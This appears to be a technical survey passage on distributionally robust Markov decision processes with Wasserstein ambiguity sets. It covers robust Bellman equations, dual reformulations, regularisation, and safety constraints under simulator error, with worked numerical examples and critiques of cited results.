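The highest robust value V_ε* solves an equation that differs from the ordinary Bellman equation by one extra minimum:

V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + γ × min over μ of E_μ[V(s′)] },

where μ ranges over the ball around P̂(·|s,a). In this robust Bellman equation the planner picks an action, the adversary answers with the worst next-state distribution for that action, and play continues from wherever the system lands.

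### What the equation's solution means

T(V) denotes the right-hand side of the equation. If two guesses for V differ by at most δ at every state, their averages under any one distribution also differ by at most δ. Taking the minimum over distributions and then the maximum over actions cannot increase this difference, and discounting multiplies it by γ, so after applying T the guesses differ by at most γδ. T is therefore a contraction, so the equation has exactly one solution and repeated updates converge to it, as in the ordinary case. If the planner stops when the guess is within δ of the solution, the best policy under that guess loses at most 2γδ/(1 − γ) of robust value, as Grand-Clément proves for finitely many states and actions.

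Grand-Clément points out that this argument does not use rectangularity, but the next step, which shows that the solution is the best robust value, needs it. Let V be the solution, and let P° be the kernel formed by choosing a distribution that attains the minimum at each state and action. P° belongs to the set because the set is rectangular. Under P° the robust equation becomes an ordinary Bellman equation, so V is the highest return that any policy, with or without memory, can get against P°. No policy can therefore have a robust value above V. The stationary deterministic policy that plays a maximising action in every state has a robust value of exactly V, because every kernel in the set gives it at least as much at each step as P° does.

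Without rectangularity, the recursion can be too pessimistic. Suppose the ambiguity set contains only two kernels for the cart, one for a slope that pushes it one centimetre to the right everywhere and one for a slope that pushes it one centimetre to the left everywhere. Starting from 0.3, the full-speed policy returns −0.674 on the right-hand slope and −0.609 on the left-hand one. From −0.3, the two returns are swapped. If the cart is equally likely to start at either point, its expected return is −0.641 on either slope. The recursion for this policy takes the minimum at each state separately, so it gives −0.674 at both starting points, which corresponds to a slope that always pushes the cart away from the mark. This is still a valid lower bound, but no kernel in the set attains it.

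With an s-rectangular set, the adversary's choices for different actions are linked, so randomising between actions can help the planner. Grand-Clément shows that a stationary policy is still optimal if the set is also convex and compact, though it may have to randomise. With a separate ball for each state and action, the planner has no reason to randomise, because the adversary responds to the action already selected.

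For continuous states, the same results need regularity conditions. Yang (2018) proves them for balls around the disturbance distribution, assuming compact sets of available actions and continuity conditions on the dynamics. Costs may be unbounded if they do not grow too fast. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) proves the recursion for next-state balls, a fixed number of steps, and compact state and action sets.

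The disturbance version is also pessimistic, for a different reason. Yang assumes that all disturbances come from one unknown distribution but lets the adversary change it over time, and concedes that this gives the adversary more freedom than necessary. The worst adversary needs only a rule that depends on the current state. Such a rule can still use one disturbance distribution on the left of the track and another on the right, even though a motor with a single noise source would have the same distribution on both sides.

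### From a search over distributions to one multiplier

Every application of T requires finding the lowest average of V under any distribution in a ball. The ball usually contains infinitely many distributions, even when the simulator predicts a single point, but duality makes the calculation manageable.

The adversary chooses a coupling that moves the mass at each predicted point x to one or more destinations y. It wants E[V(y)] to be low, and its travel budget is E[d(x,y)] ≤ ε. Now charge it λ per unit of distance and refund λε. An adversary within its budget pays no more than it gets back, so

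E[V(y)] ≥ E[V(y) + λ d(x,y)] − λε.

The right-hand side can only fall if each x goes to whichever destination is cheapest for it, with no regard to the budget. Hence, for every λ ≥ 0,

E[V(y)] ≥ E[ min over y of { V(y) + λ d(x,y) } ] − λε, where x follows P̂(·|s,a).

The duality theorem adds that the best of these lower bounds is exact:

min over μ of E_μ[V] = max over λ ≥ 0 of ( E[ min over y of { V(y) + λ d(x,y) } ] − λε ).

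There is no gap because the lowest average value that the adversary can reach is a convex function of its budget. It is convex because the adversary can always mix two ways of moving the mass. A straight line with slope −λ therefore touches the function's graph from below at ε, so λ is the rate at which a little more budget would lower the value.

Yang's Proposition 1 is this statement for costs and N recorded disturbances. It has one auxiliary variable per recorded disturbance and one constraint for every value the disturbance could take. The planner can choose the action and λ in a single optimisation, since both are now minimised over. Hafsi and colleagues take the version for rewards and next-state balls from a theorem by Blanchet and Murthy. For a W2 ball, d² and ε² replace d and ε.

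With W1, it is enough to search over λ from 0 to the Lipschitz constant L_V. Once λ reaches L_V, moving probability mass reduces V by no more than the transport penalty adds, so all the mass can stay in place and a higher λ only lowers the bound. Hafsi and colleagues obtain a finite limit on λ without any Lipschitz constant. Because the mass can always stay in place, the bound is at most the largest value of V minus λε, which eventually falls below the bound at λ = 0.

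Every λ in the derivation gives a valid lower bound, so a planner who stops the search for λ too early gets a guarantee that is too low but still true. If the search over y misses the worst destination, however, the computed minimum is too high and the guarantee may be false. This is a concern when V has many local minima.

### What the worst distribution looks like

At the best λ, each predicted point moves to a destination that minimises V(y) + λ d(x,y). Some points may have two equally good destinations, one near and one far. The adversary can send these points to their far destinations one at a time until the budget runs out, and only the last may have to be split between its two destinations. So if the simulator's distribution consists of N equally weighted data points, some worst distribution has at most N + 1 points, because at most one data point is split in two. Yang gives this form,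 assuming that a worst distribution exists.

Suppose that the only positions are 0, 1 and 10, with values 0, 5 and −50, and that the simulator predicts position 1 for certain. Let ε be 0.2. Moving mass from position 1 to position 0 lowers the value by 5 per unit of distance, while moving it to position 10 lowers the value by 55/9 = 6.11 per unit. The worst model in the ball therefore has 0.2/9 = 0.0222 of the mass at position 10 and the rest at position 1. The average value falls by 0.2 × 6.11 = 1.22, from 5 to 3.78.

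The dual gives the same answer. Its expression is

min{ 5, λ, −50 + 9λ } − 0.2λ.

The last term in the braces is the smallest up to λ = 55/9 ≈ 6.11, and the expression rises until then. Beyond that point the minimum stays at 5 and the expression falls, so its maximum is 5 − 1.22 = 3.78.

Changing the set, or moving the bad position, changes the adversary's choice:

| Case | Adversary's move | Worst average value |
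|---|---|---|
| W1 ball, radius 0.2 | 0.0222 of the mass to position 10 | 3.78 |
| W1 ball, radius 0.2, bad position at 100 | 0.2 of the mass to position 0 | 4 |
| W2 ball, radius 0.2 | 0.04 of the mass to position 0 | 4.8 |
| Total-variation ball, radius 0.2 | 0.2 of the mass to position 10 | −6 |

Total variation lets the adversary move a fifth of the mass any distance, so its answer would be −6 even if the bad position were a thousand units away. All distances in the example are at least 1, so the W1 ball lies inside the total-variation ball of the same radius and cannot give a worse result. (Yang's Proposition 5 describes a worst distribution in which every data point splits into two equal halves. As printed, that is too restrictive. Half the mass cannot move even one unit here on a budget of 0.2, so the adversary could do nothing.)

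The worst distribution can also change abruptly. If position 10 had value −40 instead of −50, both destinations would reduce the planner's expected value by 5 per unit of distance, and a slight change in V would make the adversary switch from one to the other. Hafsi and colleagues say these switches are the real obstacle to differentiating the robust value with respect to a policy's parameters.

On a continuous track, the shape of V determines which kind of error the planner guards against. Rare, large errors lower the expected value most where V falls increasingly steeply with distance, while frequent, small ones do so where it levels off. The cart's simulated value function steepens, falling from 0 at the mark to −4.14 at either end of the track. When the simulator predicts the mark and ε is one centimetre, missing by a centimetre every time lowers the average by 0.01, while landing at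 the end of the track once in a hundred tries lowers it by 0.041. The W1 adversary therefore chooses the rare, large error, even though the motor cannot move the cart more than ten centimetres. A modeller who knows this limit can exclude the impossible destinations from the minimum over y, or use a higher-order distance.

### The link to regularisation

Robustness is sometimes equivalent to regularisation, which adds a penalty to the quantity being minimised so that the fitted model does not depend too heavily on the data at hand. Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, describe a result by Xu and colleagues that guarding against bad data in linear regression is the same problem as penalising large coefficients. If an adversary may shift the recorded data for each predictor i by a vector of length up to cᵢ, the worst-case error equals the ordinary error plus the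 sum of cᵢ|βᵢ|, where βᵢ is the coefficient of predictor i.

For a W1 ball the corresponding penalty is the steepness of the value function, because the dual form of W1 gives

min over μ of E_μ[V] ≥ E[V(x)] − ε L_V, where x follows P̂(·|s,a).

The bound is exact if the adversary can use its whole budget ε on moves along which V falls at its steepest rate. This is possible when the longest such moves from the predicted points have a probability-weighted average length of at least ε.

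In the three-position example, the steepest fall is from position 1 to position 10, so the bound is exact up to a radius of 9. If the simulator had predicted position 0 instead, the steepest fall from there would have been to position 10, at 5 per unit. The worst case would then have been −1, while the bound gives −1.22.

Suppose the planner replaces the inner minimum by this bound throughout the robust Bellman equation. The penalty γεL_V is the same for every state and action, so the solution is

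V̂*(s) − γ ε L_V/(1 − γ), with L_V the Lipschitz constant of V̂*.

The simulator's optimal value minus the value-error bound is a valid lower limit on the robust value, and it needs no computation beyond ordinary planning. But subtracting a constant leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged, so the planner still chooses the simulator's optimal policy. If the bound is exact at every state and action, that policy is also the true robust policy. Robust planning changes behaviour only if the worst case lowers the value by less than the bound at some states or actions, because otherwise no action looks safer than another.

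For instance, the planner might choose between two actions with equal immediate rewards, one leading to position 1 and the other to an added position −4 with value 4. Position 1 is better in the simulator, by 5 to 4. At radius 0.5, the worst-case value of position 1 is 5 − 0.5 × 6.11 = 1.94. The disaster is 14 units from position −4, so the value there falls by only 3.86 per unit of radius, to 4 − 0.5 × 3.86 = 2.07, and the robust planner goes to −4. A planner that instead subtracts the Lipschitz penalty of 3.06 from both values still chooses position 1.

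*Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* contains a theorem of this kind for balls around a distribution over kernels. Each of n observed episodes yields an estimated kernel, and the centre of the ball gives each estimate weight 1/n. Derman and Mannor prove for finitely many states that the robust value of any policy satisfies

robust value ≥ average of its values under the n estimated kernels − κε.

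The coefficient κ depends on the policy and the starting state but never exceeds βγR_max/(1 − γ)², where R_max is the largest absolute reward and β is a non-negative constant. Since the ball contains its centre, the robust value lies between the lower limit and the average. For γ = 0.95, κ can be at most 380βR_max, while possible returns span 40R_max. With κ at this maximum, the lower limit is below every possible return once βε exceeds about 0.1.

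The theorem gives an inequality, whereas the robust and regularised problems are equal in the regression result. Derman and Mannor leave the tightness of the inequality to future work. They suggest subtracting the largest possible κ times ε from the average value. This amount is the same for all policies, so subtracting it certifies a policy but doesn't help choose a more robust one. A second theorem, for value functions approximated by a weighted sum of features, has the same form, but its statement puts no limit on the coefficient.

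### When a distribution over kernels adds nothing

When the ambiguity set is a ball around a distribution over kernels, the adversary in effect chooses only a mean kernel, so the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP. This holds if the system draws a new kernel at every step, independently of earlier draws, and the planner does not observe the draw.

The probability of a sequence of states is the product of the transition probabilities at each step. When the draws are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, so two distributions over kernels with the same mean give every sequence the same probability and every policy the same return. Grand-Clément adds that the set of possible means is s-rectangular if the adversary chooses its distribution for each state independently. If this set is also convex and compact, a stationary policy is optimal, whether or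 not the adversary can change its distribution over time.

In a Wasserstein ball of radius ε around N equally weighted kernel estimates, the adversary can shift each estimate as long as the average shift is at most ε. The possible means are the averages of the shifted estimates, and by the triangle inequality each lies within ε of the average of the original estimates. Planning against a ball of radius ε around that average kernel is therefore safe, though it may be slightly too cautious.

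The condition fails when the system draws its kernel once and keeps it, as each cart in a fleet keeps its own slope. In the earlier example with a good and a bad state, suppose a fair coin decides which action is good. If the system tosses the coin at every step, every policy earns 2.37. If it tosses the coin once, at the start, the policy with memory still earns 4.29, although the mean kernel is the same. Grand-Clément notes that planning for a kernel drawn once is intractable in general, even with two candidates and known odds. Derman and Mannor define their robust value by averaging over kernels that stay fixed for the whole run, so the reduction doesn't apply to their objective as written.

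### Charging the adversary instead of limiting it

Yang also studies a variant in which the adversary may choose any distribution but pays for its distance from the centre. For rewards, next-state distributions and W1, the equation becomes

V(s) = max over a of { r(s,a) + min over μ of ( γ E_μ[V(s′)] + λ W1(μ, P̂(·|s,a)) ) }.

By the same argument as before, the inner minimum equals the average of min_y [γV(y) + λ d(x,y)] over predicted points x. We no longer need to search for λ, because it is fixed in advance.

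A limited adversary can move the distribution by up to the same radius at every state and action, even where this does little damage. A charged adversary moves mass only where a unit of distance does more than λ of damage. In the three-position example, ignoring the discount, it moves all the mass to position 10 if λ is below 6.11 and none if λ is above 6.11. The same λ can therefore correspond to a radius of 9 at one state and 0 at another.

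The guarantee changes too. Let V′ be the solution of the equation and let the planner follow the policy it recommends. V′ is the smallest possible sum of return and discounted charges, so under the real kernel that sum is at least V′. Hence

real return ≥ V′(s₀) − λ/(1 − γ) × E_ρ[ W1(P*(·|s,a), P̂(·|s,a)) ],

where ρ is the policy's occupancy measure in the real system. The planner does not have to name a radius beforehand, and the bound holds for every real kernel, getting weaker as the simulator gets worse. With a ball, by contrast, the guarantee lapses if the real kernel lies outside it at a single state and action that matters.

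Yang solves the penalized version almost in closed form when costs are quadratic and the next state is a linear function of the current state, the action and a disturbance, which need not be normally distributed. The penalty is λ times the squared W2 distance between the adversary's disturbance distribution and the recorded one, which has mean zero. A matrix equation similar to the one for the ordinary linear-quadratic problem then determines a quadratic cost function. If this function is the true optimal cost, the optimal action is a fixed matrix times the state.

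The adversary's best response stretches every recorded disturbance by a common factor (in several dimensions, a matrix) and then shifts all of them by an amount proportional to the state. In one dimension, let P be the coefficient of the squared state in the cost function, and let m be the next state without any disturbance. For λ = 5γP, the adversary replaces each recorded disturbance ŵ by 1.25ŵ + 0.25m, which makes the noise a quarter larger and pushes the system a further quarter of m away from the target.

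Only the push affects the policy, because the stretching adds a constant to the cost. The control matrix therefore does not depend on how widely the recorded disturbances vary, as in the ordinary problem. The push grows with the state, so the controller has to correct more strongly than it otherwise would. As λ grows, both effects vanish, and Yang proves that the policy converges to the ordinary linear-quadratic one under standard conditions on the system. However, λ cannot be too small. In one dimension, if λ is less than γP, the damage from a large disturbance grows faster than the penalty for it, and the adversary can make the cost infinite.

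## Theorems on keeping safety constraints in the real system

A robust value limits how low the return can fall, but a policy with a high return can still cause damage. A robot that reaches its goal quickly may earn enough reward to outweigh a few collisions. Engineers therefore often specify safety constraints separately from the reward. They may limit the expected cumulative cost of a run, where the cost c(s,a) is a second signal, for example 1 for every step in which the robot touches an obstacle. Or they may limit the probability that the system ever enters a set of unsafe states.

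With discounting, these two requirements can differ greatly. Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the run. For γ = 0.95, a crash at step 50 adds only 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077 to the discounted cost. A policy that crashes at that step in 60% of its runs has an expected cost of 0.046, so it meets a budget of 0.05.

### A budget on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process asks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected discounted cost

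C(π) = E[c(s₀,a₀) + γ c(s₁,a₁) + γ² c(s₂,a₂) + …]

is at most a budget d. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, consider a planner who must meet the budget on first contact with the real system and can train only in simulation. The planner has a family of simulator kernels P̂_ξ, where ξ stands for physical parameters such as mass or friction, and a distribution over ξ. Domain randomisation trains one policy over many simulators drawn from this distribution, and in its constrained form it requires the average simulated cost to be at most d.

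That average may be lower than the real cost C*(π). Lemma 4.1 limits the shortfall:

C*(π) ≤ E_ξ[Ĉ_ξ(π)] + γL_C/(1 − γ) × E_ξ E_ρ[ W1(P̂_ξ(·|s,a), P*(·|s,a)) ].

Here Ĉ_ξ is the cost in simulator ξ, ρ is the policy's occupancy measure in that simulator, and L_C is the Lipschitz constant of the policy's cost value function in the real system. For a single simulator, the bound is the earlier weighted value-error bound with cost in place of reward. Averaging over ξ gives the lemma.

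As and colleagues construct an example in which every simulator is nearly right but domain randomisation still exceeds the budget. The states are the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line. The run starts at 0 and moves after one step to 1 or 2, where it stays. State 1 gives a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1 at every step, and state 2 has neither. In every simulator, a bold action leads to state 1 with probability ½ + ε and a cautious one with probability ½. In the real system both probabilities are higher by ε, so the W1 distance between the simulated and real transitions from state 0 is exactly ε. The budget is γ(½ + ε)/(1 − γ). In simulation, the bold action's expected cost equals the budget and its expected reward is higher than the cautious action's, so domain randomisation chooses it and exceeds the budget in the real system.

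The lemma holds with equality here. The cost value function is 1/(1 − γ) at state 1 and 0 at state 2, so L_C = 1/(1 − γ). The simulators are wrong only at the start, which has weight 1 − γ in the occupancy measure. The correction is therefore γε/(1 − γ), which equals the amount by which the simulators underestimate the cost.

### From the gap to a penalty

Dividing an average under the occupancy measure by 1 − γ turns it into a discounted sum. The correction in the lemma is thus itself a cumulative cost, which the policy incurs at a rate of γL_C W1 per step. So the planner can add it to the cost signal and train on

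c̃(s,a) = c(s,a) + γL_C × max over ξ of W1(P̂_ξ(·|s,a), P*(·|s,a)).

Taking the maximum makes the penalty the same in all simulators. By the lemma, the average simulated value of c̃ for any policy is at least that policy's real cost, so a policy that keeps the penalised cost within d in simulation also keeps its real cost within d. Theorem 4.2 states this for the best policy for the penalised problem, but its proof covers every policy that meets the penalised budget. A suboptimal policy that meets this budget therefore has a lower return but is still safe. Training requires neither an adversary nor rectangularity, because the penalty already accounts for the error.

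The penalty that As and colleagues print has the coefficient γL_C/(1 − γ) instead of γL_C. Since C adds up costs over time, this counts the factor 1/(1 − γ) twice. The theorem remains true, because a larger penalty is still safe, but for γ = 0.95 the penalty is twenty times larger than it needs to be. In the three-state example with ε = 0.01, the budget is 9.69 and the costs are:

| | Bold action | Cautious action |
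|---|---|---|
| Simulated cost | 9.69 | 9.50 |
| Real cost | 9.88 | 9.69 |
| Simulated cost with penalty γL_C W1 | 9.88 | 9.69 |
| Simulated cost with the printed penalty | 13.49 | 13.30 |

The planner picks the cautious action, the only safe one, when it uses the smaller penalty. No policy meets the budget under the printed penalty, even though a safe policy exists.

### Conditions for the guarantee

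Theorem 4.2 assumes that the penalised problem has a solution. If it has none, the only remedies As and colleagues see are a better simulator or safe learning on the real system. A larger gap makes the assumption harder to meet. For example, if γ = 0.95, as before, and costs are between 0 and 1 per step, no policy can cost more than 20. With L_C = 6.9 and a gap of 0.01 everywhere, also as before, the smaller penalty adds 1.3 to the cost of every policy, so a budget of 2 leaves 0.7 for simulated costs. The printed penalty adds 26, so no budget below 26 can be met, even though every policy would meet a budget of 20 without the penalty.

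A constant penalty on the cost changes the planner's choice because it tightens the budget, unlike the constant penalty on the reward in the previous section. When the gap varies between states, the penalty also steers the policy away from states where the simulators are poor. Some of those states may be safe and rewarding in reality, and the theorem does not bound the return lost by avoiding them.

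The penalty must also be at least as large as the true one, but the planner knows neither L_C nor the distance to the real kernel, so As and colleagues substitute a multiple of the disagreement among the simulators' predictions. In practice, the guarantee is only as good as that estimate. *Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) instead gets the radius from an adaptive controller, which corrects the system's behaviour during operation and certifies how far the dynamics can stray from the model, without samples from the unknown distribution. The resulting safety guarantee applies stage by stage.

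L_C raises two further problems. First, As and colleagues state the Lipschitz assumption in the 1-norm, which sums the differences in all coordinates, but build W1 on Euclidean distance. In n dimensions, a function with constant L in the 1-norm can have a constant as large as L√n in Euclidean distance, so the penalty may have to grow by that factor. Second, the cost can jump. For their four-legged robot, it is 1 whenever any joint angle exceeds 75% of its limit and 0 otherwise. Such a jump generally makes the cost value function jump too, and then no finite L_C exists.

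### Why unsafe sets need a margin

The same obstacle appears for any limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe set U. The probability that the next state lies in U is the expectation of the indicator of U, a function that equals 1 inside the set and 0 outside. This function jumps at the boundary of U, so it is not Lipschitz and the dual form of W1 gives no bound. As with the sheer drop at the end of the track, a tiny error in position can raise the risk from 0 to 1.

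A safety margin repairs this. Take a coupling of the simulated next state x̂ and the real next state x* whose average distance is at most ε. Gracia, Boskos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient strategy synthesis for switched stochastic systems with distributional uncertainty*, note that a coupling with the smallest average distance always exists. If x* is in U, then either x̂ is within r of U or the two points are more than r apart. By Markov's inequality, a distance that averages ε exceeds r with probability at most ε/r. Hence

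P*(next state in U) ≤ P̂(next state within r of U) + ε/r.

The dual form gives a slightly sharper version. We replace the indicator with a ramp that equals 1 on U and falls linearly to 0 at distance r. The ramp has Lipschitz constant 1/r, so its expectation changes by at most ε/r, and it is never smaller than the indicator. A ramp would also work for the robot's joint limits, but the cost would then start before the limit.

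For ε = 0.01 and r = 0.1, the extra term is 0.1, and the bound is tight. Suppose the cart is unsafe within ten centimetres of either end of the track, so that U begins at 0.9, and the simulator predicts a position of 0.8. The W1 ball of radius 0.01 contains a distribution with 90% of its mass at 0.8 and 10% at 0.9, and its risk is exactly 0.1.

If we add up the terms for each step, the bound soon becomes useless over a whole run. Fifty steps at 0.1 each give an upper limit of 5 on a probability, which can't exceed 1 anyway. Reducing the sum to 0.05 would require a ten-metre margin on a two-metre track. The simulated part of the bound also needs care, because each step starts from where the real cart is, and the simulated cart may never have gone there.

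Stronger assumptions on the error shrink the extra term. For a W_p ball of radius ε, the term is (ε/r)^p, so W2 gives 0.01 per step with the same numbers. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (2026) uses the ∞-Wasserstein distance, the limit of W_p for large p, to design a safety filter, which overrides a controller's unsafe commands. In a ball of radius ε for this distance, no probability mass moves farther than ε, so the extra term is zero for any margin larger than ε. However, this assumption excludes even very rare errors larger than ε.

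### Following the risk through time

Adding the terms charges the full ε/r at every step, even when the cart is nowhere near U. Robust dynamic programming charges what the adversary can actually gain from each state. Let p_k(s) be the worst-case probability of reaching U within k steps from s. It equals 1 on U, p₀ is 0 elsewhere, and for a fixed policy π and a state s outside U

p_{k+1}(s) = max over μ of E_μ[p_k(s′)],

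where μ ranges over the ball around P̂(·|s, π(s)).

Suppose the cart starts at the mark and always moves back towards it at full speed. The simulator then predicts that the cart will be at the mark at every step. With a radius of 0.01, the adversary does best by sending 0.01/0.9 = 1.1% of the mass straight to the unsafe zone, 90 centimetres away. Moving mass part of the way gains less, since the policy brings the cart back. After 50 steps the worst-case risk is 1 − (1 − 0.0111)⁵⁰ = 0.43, which is high but more informative than a bound of 5, since a probability cannot exceed 1.

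The remaining risk comes entirely from leaps of 90 centimetres. If the modeller again excludes landings more than ten centimetres from the predicted point, the risk is zero. One full command then cancels the largest possible error, so a cart that starts at the mark always stays within ten centimetres of it.

Mazumdar, Hou and Wisniewski (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes*, apply the recursion to a process with finitely many states, where a run ends when it reaches a goal state or an unsafe state. They compute the highest probability, over all kernels in an (s,a)-rectangular W1 set, that a given policy reaches an unsafe state before a goal. This probability equals the worst-case expected total cost when entering an unsafe state has an undiscounted cost of 1, so a robust Bellman equation applies, and its inner problem again reduces to a search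 for one multiplier λ. They call the process robustly p-safe if this probability is at most p from every state that is neither a goal nor unsafe.

The average of the worst-case risks over the policy's actions, which they present as an upper bound, equals the policy's worst-case risk, because in a rectangular set one kernel can be the worst for all actions at once.

Mazumdar and colleagues give a numerical example with eleven states, numbered 1 to 11. States 8 and 10 are goals, 9 and 11 are unsafe, and the policy picks one of two actions with equal probability. The distance between two states is the difference between their numbers. They report that the risk from state 1 rises from 0.173 at radius 0 to 0.443 at radius 0.25, and conclude that the process is robustly 0.5-safe up to that radius.

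The reported risks do not match the transition probabilities printed beside them. From state 7, the two actions lead to the unsafe state 11 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, so the risk is 0.5, yet the paper gives 0.35. This is the result of counting entries into unsafe states under the second action only, and the same slip would explain the other entries at radius 0. A recalculation from the printed probabilities gives:

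| Starting state | Reported risk, radius 0 | Recalculated risk, radius 0 | Recalculated risk, radius 0.05 | Added by the adversary's move at this state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.350 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.050 |
| 6 | 0.184 | 0.263 | 0.339 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.267 | 0.381 | 0.456 | 0.011 |
| 1 | 0.173 | 0.331 | 0.408 | 0.005 |

State 7 is already at the limit of 0.5 when the simulator is exact, so the process fails the test at every positive radius.

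The last column shows why the recursion helps. At states 6 and 7, the adversary can move mass from a goal to an unsafe state next to it, so a radius of 0.05 raises the risk by the full 0.05. From state 1, the simulator leads only to states 2 and 3, whose risks differ by about 0.11, so shifting mass from one to the other adds only 0.005. The risk from state 1 rises by 0.077 in total, compared with 0.20 if 0.05 were added for each of the up to four steps in a simulated run.

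The numerical results also depend on how the designers numbered the states. If the goals' numbers had been far from those of the unsafe states, the same radius would have permitted much less harm. A radius of 0.25 has no physical meaning here because it is based on distances between labels.

### Reaching a target while avoiding obstacles

For switched systems with continuous states, Gracia and colleagues turn the recursion into a finite calculation that keeps the guarantee. The controller of a switched system chooses among finitely many modes. In mode u the next state is f_u(x) + v, where the function f_u is known and the distribution of the noise v lies in a Wasserstein ball around a nominal distribution. As in Yang's disturbance model, the guarantee does not cover errors in the equations of motion. The aim is a high reach-avoid probability, which is the probability of reaching a target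 region before leaving the safe set.

The first step is to divide the safe set into cells and treat everything outside it as one absorbing unsafe state. Points in the same cell may have different probabilities of moving to another cell, so each transition gets a lower and an upper probability under the nominal noise. To account for uncertainty about the noise, an adversary chooses any distribution over cells within these bounds and then moves its mass between cells, with a total transport cost of at most ε^p for a W_p ball of radius ε. The cost per unit of mass moved between two cells is the p-th power of the shortest distance between them. Moving mass between the same cells in the real system costs at least this much, so the resulting set of distributions over cells contains the cell probabilities of every real system in the ball.

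The recursion for the best strategy sets the probability to 1 on the target and elsewhere computes

p_{k+1}(q) = max over a of min over μ of Σ μ(q′) p_k(q′),

where q and q′ are cells and μ ranges over the finite set for q and a. Each inner minimum is a linear program. Running the same recursion for the resulting strategy with a maximum over μ gives an upper probability. Theorem 6.10 proves that the true reach-avoid probability lies between the two values, for every starting point in the cell and every noise distribution in the ball. For runs without a time limit, they prove that the recursion converges and that some stationary strategy is optimal. But picking a maximising action in every cell may not be enough, because such actions can lead the system round in circles for ever. Their construction selects among the maximising actions those that make progress towards the target.

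The finite set is somewhat too large. Neighbouring cells touch, so the shortest distance between them is zero, and the adversary can move probability mass into the next cell without using any of the allowed Wasserstein distance. A finer grid reduces this slack but takes longer to compute.

Gracia and colleagues measure the precision of the guarantee by the gap between the upper and lower probabilities, averaged over all cells. All their experiments use W2:

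| System | Steps | Radius | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle with eight headings | 40 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Same vehicle | 40 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Same vehicle | 40 | 0.015 | 0.33 |
| Same vehicle, separate interval for each cell | 40 | 0.005 | 0.83 |
| Nonlinear system with four modes | 15 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Linear system with five modes, little noise | no limit | 0.013 | 0.13 |
| Same system, more noise | no limit | 0.0013 | 0.47 |

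The upper probability for the vehicle was the same at all three radii, so the gap grows only because the lower probability falls. Tripling the radius reduces the guaranteed probability by 0.28 on average. For comparison, the one-step bound with a margin of 0.05 adds (0.005/0.05)² = 0.01 per step at the smallest radius, or 0.4 over 40 steps.

The row with separate intervals uses the same radius but gives each destination cell its own lowest and highest probability over the ball. An adversary can then push many cells to their worst values at once, although doing so in the real system would exceed the transport budget many times over. Separate intervals therefore lose the shared budget, which provides most of the benefit of a Wasserstein ball. The gap of 0.83 leaves hardly any guarantee, and the strategy computed this way failed at the task.

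With little noise, the strategy reached the target in nearly all simulations of the five-mode system. With more noise, the average success rate was 0.802, and the rate from each starting point stayed between the computed limits. Because these simulations draw the noise from particular distributions, they can reveal an error in the limits but cannot show that the lower limit is as high as it could be. The last row of the table has a wide gap between the limits despite having the smallest radius, which suggests that the grid and the spread of the noise can matter as much as the radius. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) treats a similar problem, in which an adversary chooses the disturbance distribution from a Wasserstein ball at every time step.

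### When reward and cost have different worst cases

A reach-avoid probability combines success and safety in one number, so one adversary is enough. In a robust constrained problem, the planner wants the highest worst-case return among policies whose worst-case cost is within the budget, and As and colleagues point out that different kernels may minimise the return and maximise the cost.

Imagine a single step on a track from 0 to 1. The reward equals the final position, and the cost is the distance by which the cart passes 0.4. The simulator predicts 0.5, and the W1 radius is 0.1. The worst kernel for the reward drags the cart back to 0.4, and the worst for the cost pushes it on to 0.6:

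| Next-state distribution | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Worst for reward, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Worst for cost, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Worst for reward minus cost, 20% at 0 and 80% at 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.08 |

A robust planner has to assume a reward of 0.4 and a cost of 0.2, although no single distribution in the ball produces both. Solvers for ordinary constrained problems often maximize reward minus a multiple of cost. If such a solver trains against the worst kernel for this combination, with a multiple of 1, the cost it computes is 0.08, which is lower than in the simulator. It would accept this action under a budget of 0.15, even though another kernel in the ball gives a cost of 0.2.

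The remedy is to compute the worst-case cost separately, with its own adversary. According to As and colleagues, Kitamura and others have an algorithm with guarantees for both safety and optimality. It uses an epigraph form, fixing a target return and checking whether some policy can meet both the target and the budget, each under its own worst kernel. SPiDR avoids the conflict by making only the cost pessimistic. It maximises the average simulated return, so Theorem 4.2 gives no guarantee on the real return. The argument behind Lemma 4.1 would give a lower bound on the real return if the planner also knew a Lipschitz constant for the reward's value function.

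## Worked cases in which the error bound is exact, loose or uninformative

The value-error bound γL_rε/((1 − γ)(1 − γL_P)) holds for every system with the given constants. A system with no choices and a single number s as its state attains it. The simulator moves s to L_P s, the real system moves it to L_P s + ε, and the reward is L_r s. Start both at 0. The simulated state stays there, while the real one is at ε(1 + L_P + … + L_Pⁿ⁻¹) after n steps. Multiplying by γⁿL_r and summing over n gives

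L_r ε Σ γⁿ (1 + L_P + … + L_Pⁿ⁻¹) = γL_r ε/((1 − γ)(1 − γL_P)),

which is the bound itself. With γ = 0.95, L_r = 1, L_P = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the real state creeps up towards 0.1 and the returns differ by 1.31.

The bound holds with equality only if the error shifts the state in the same direction at every step and the value function is equally steep at every state the system visits. If the shift of 0.01 alternated between right and left, the one-step W1 error would be unchanged, but the difference in return would fall from 1.31 to 0.034.

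### When the bound exceeds every possible return

If L_P is raised to 1.05, the bound becomes 76. This is still exact for the linear system, because the reward grows without limit. Most tasks have bounded rewards, though, and with rewards between 0 and 1 no return can exceed 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. For these tasks, the bound is uninformative once L_P is above 1.043, because it then exceeds 20. When L_P is at least 1/0.95 ≈ 1.053, γL_P is at least 1 and the derivation gives no finite bound.

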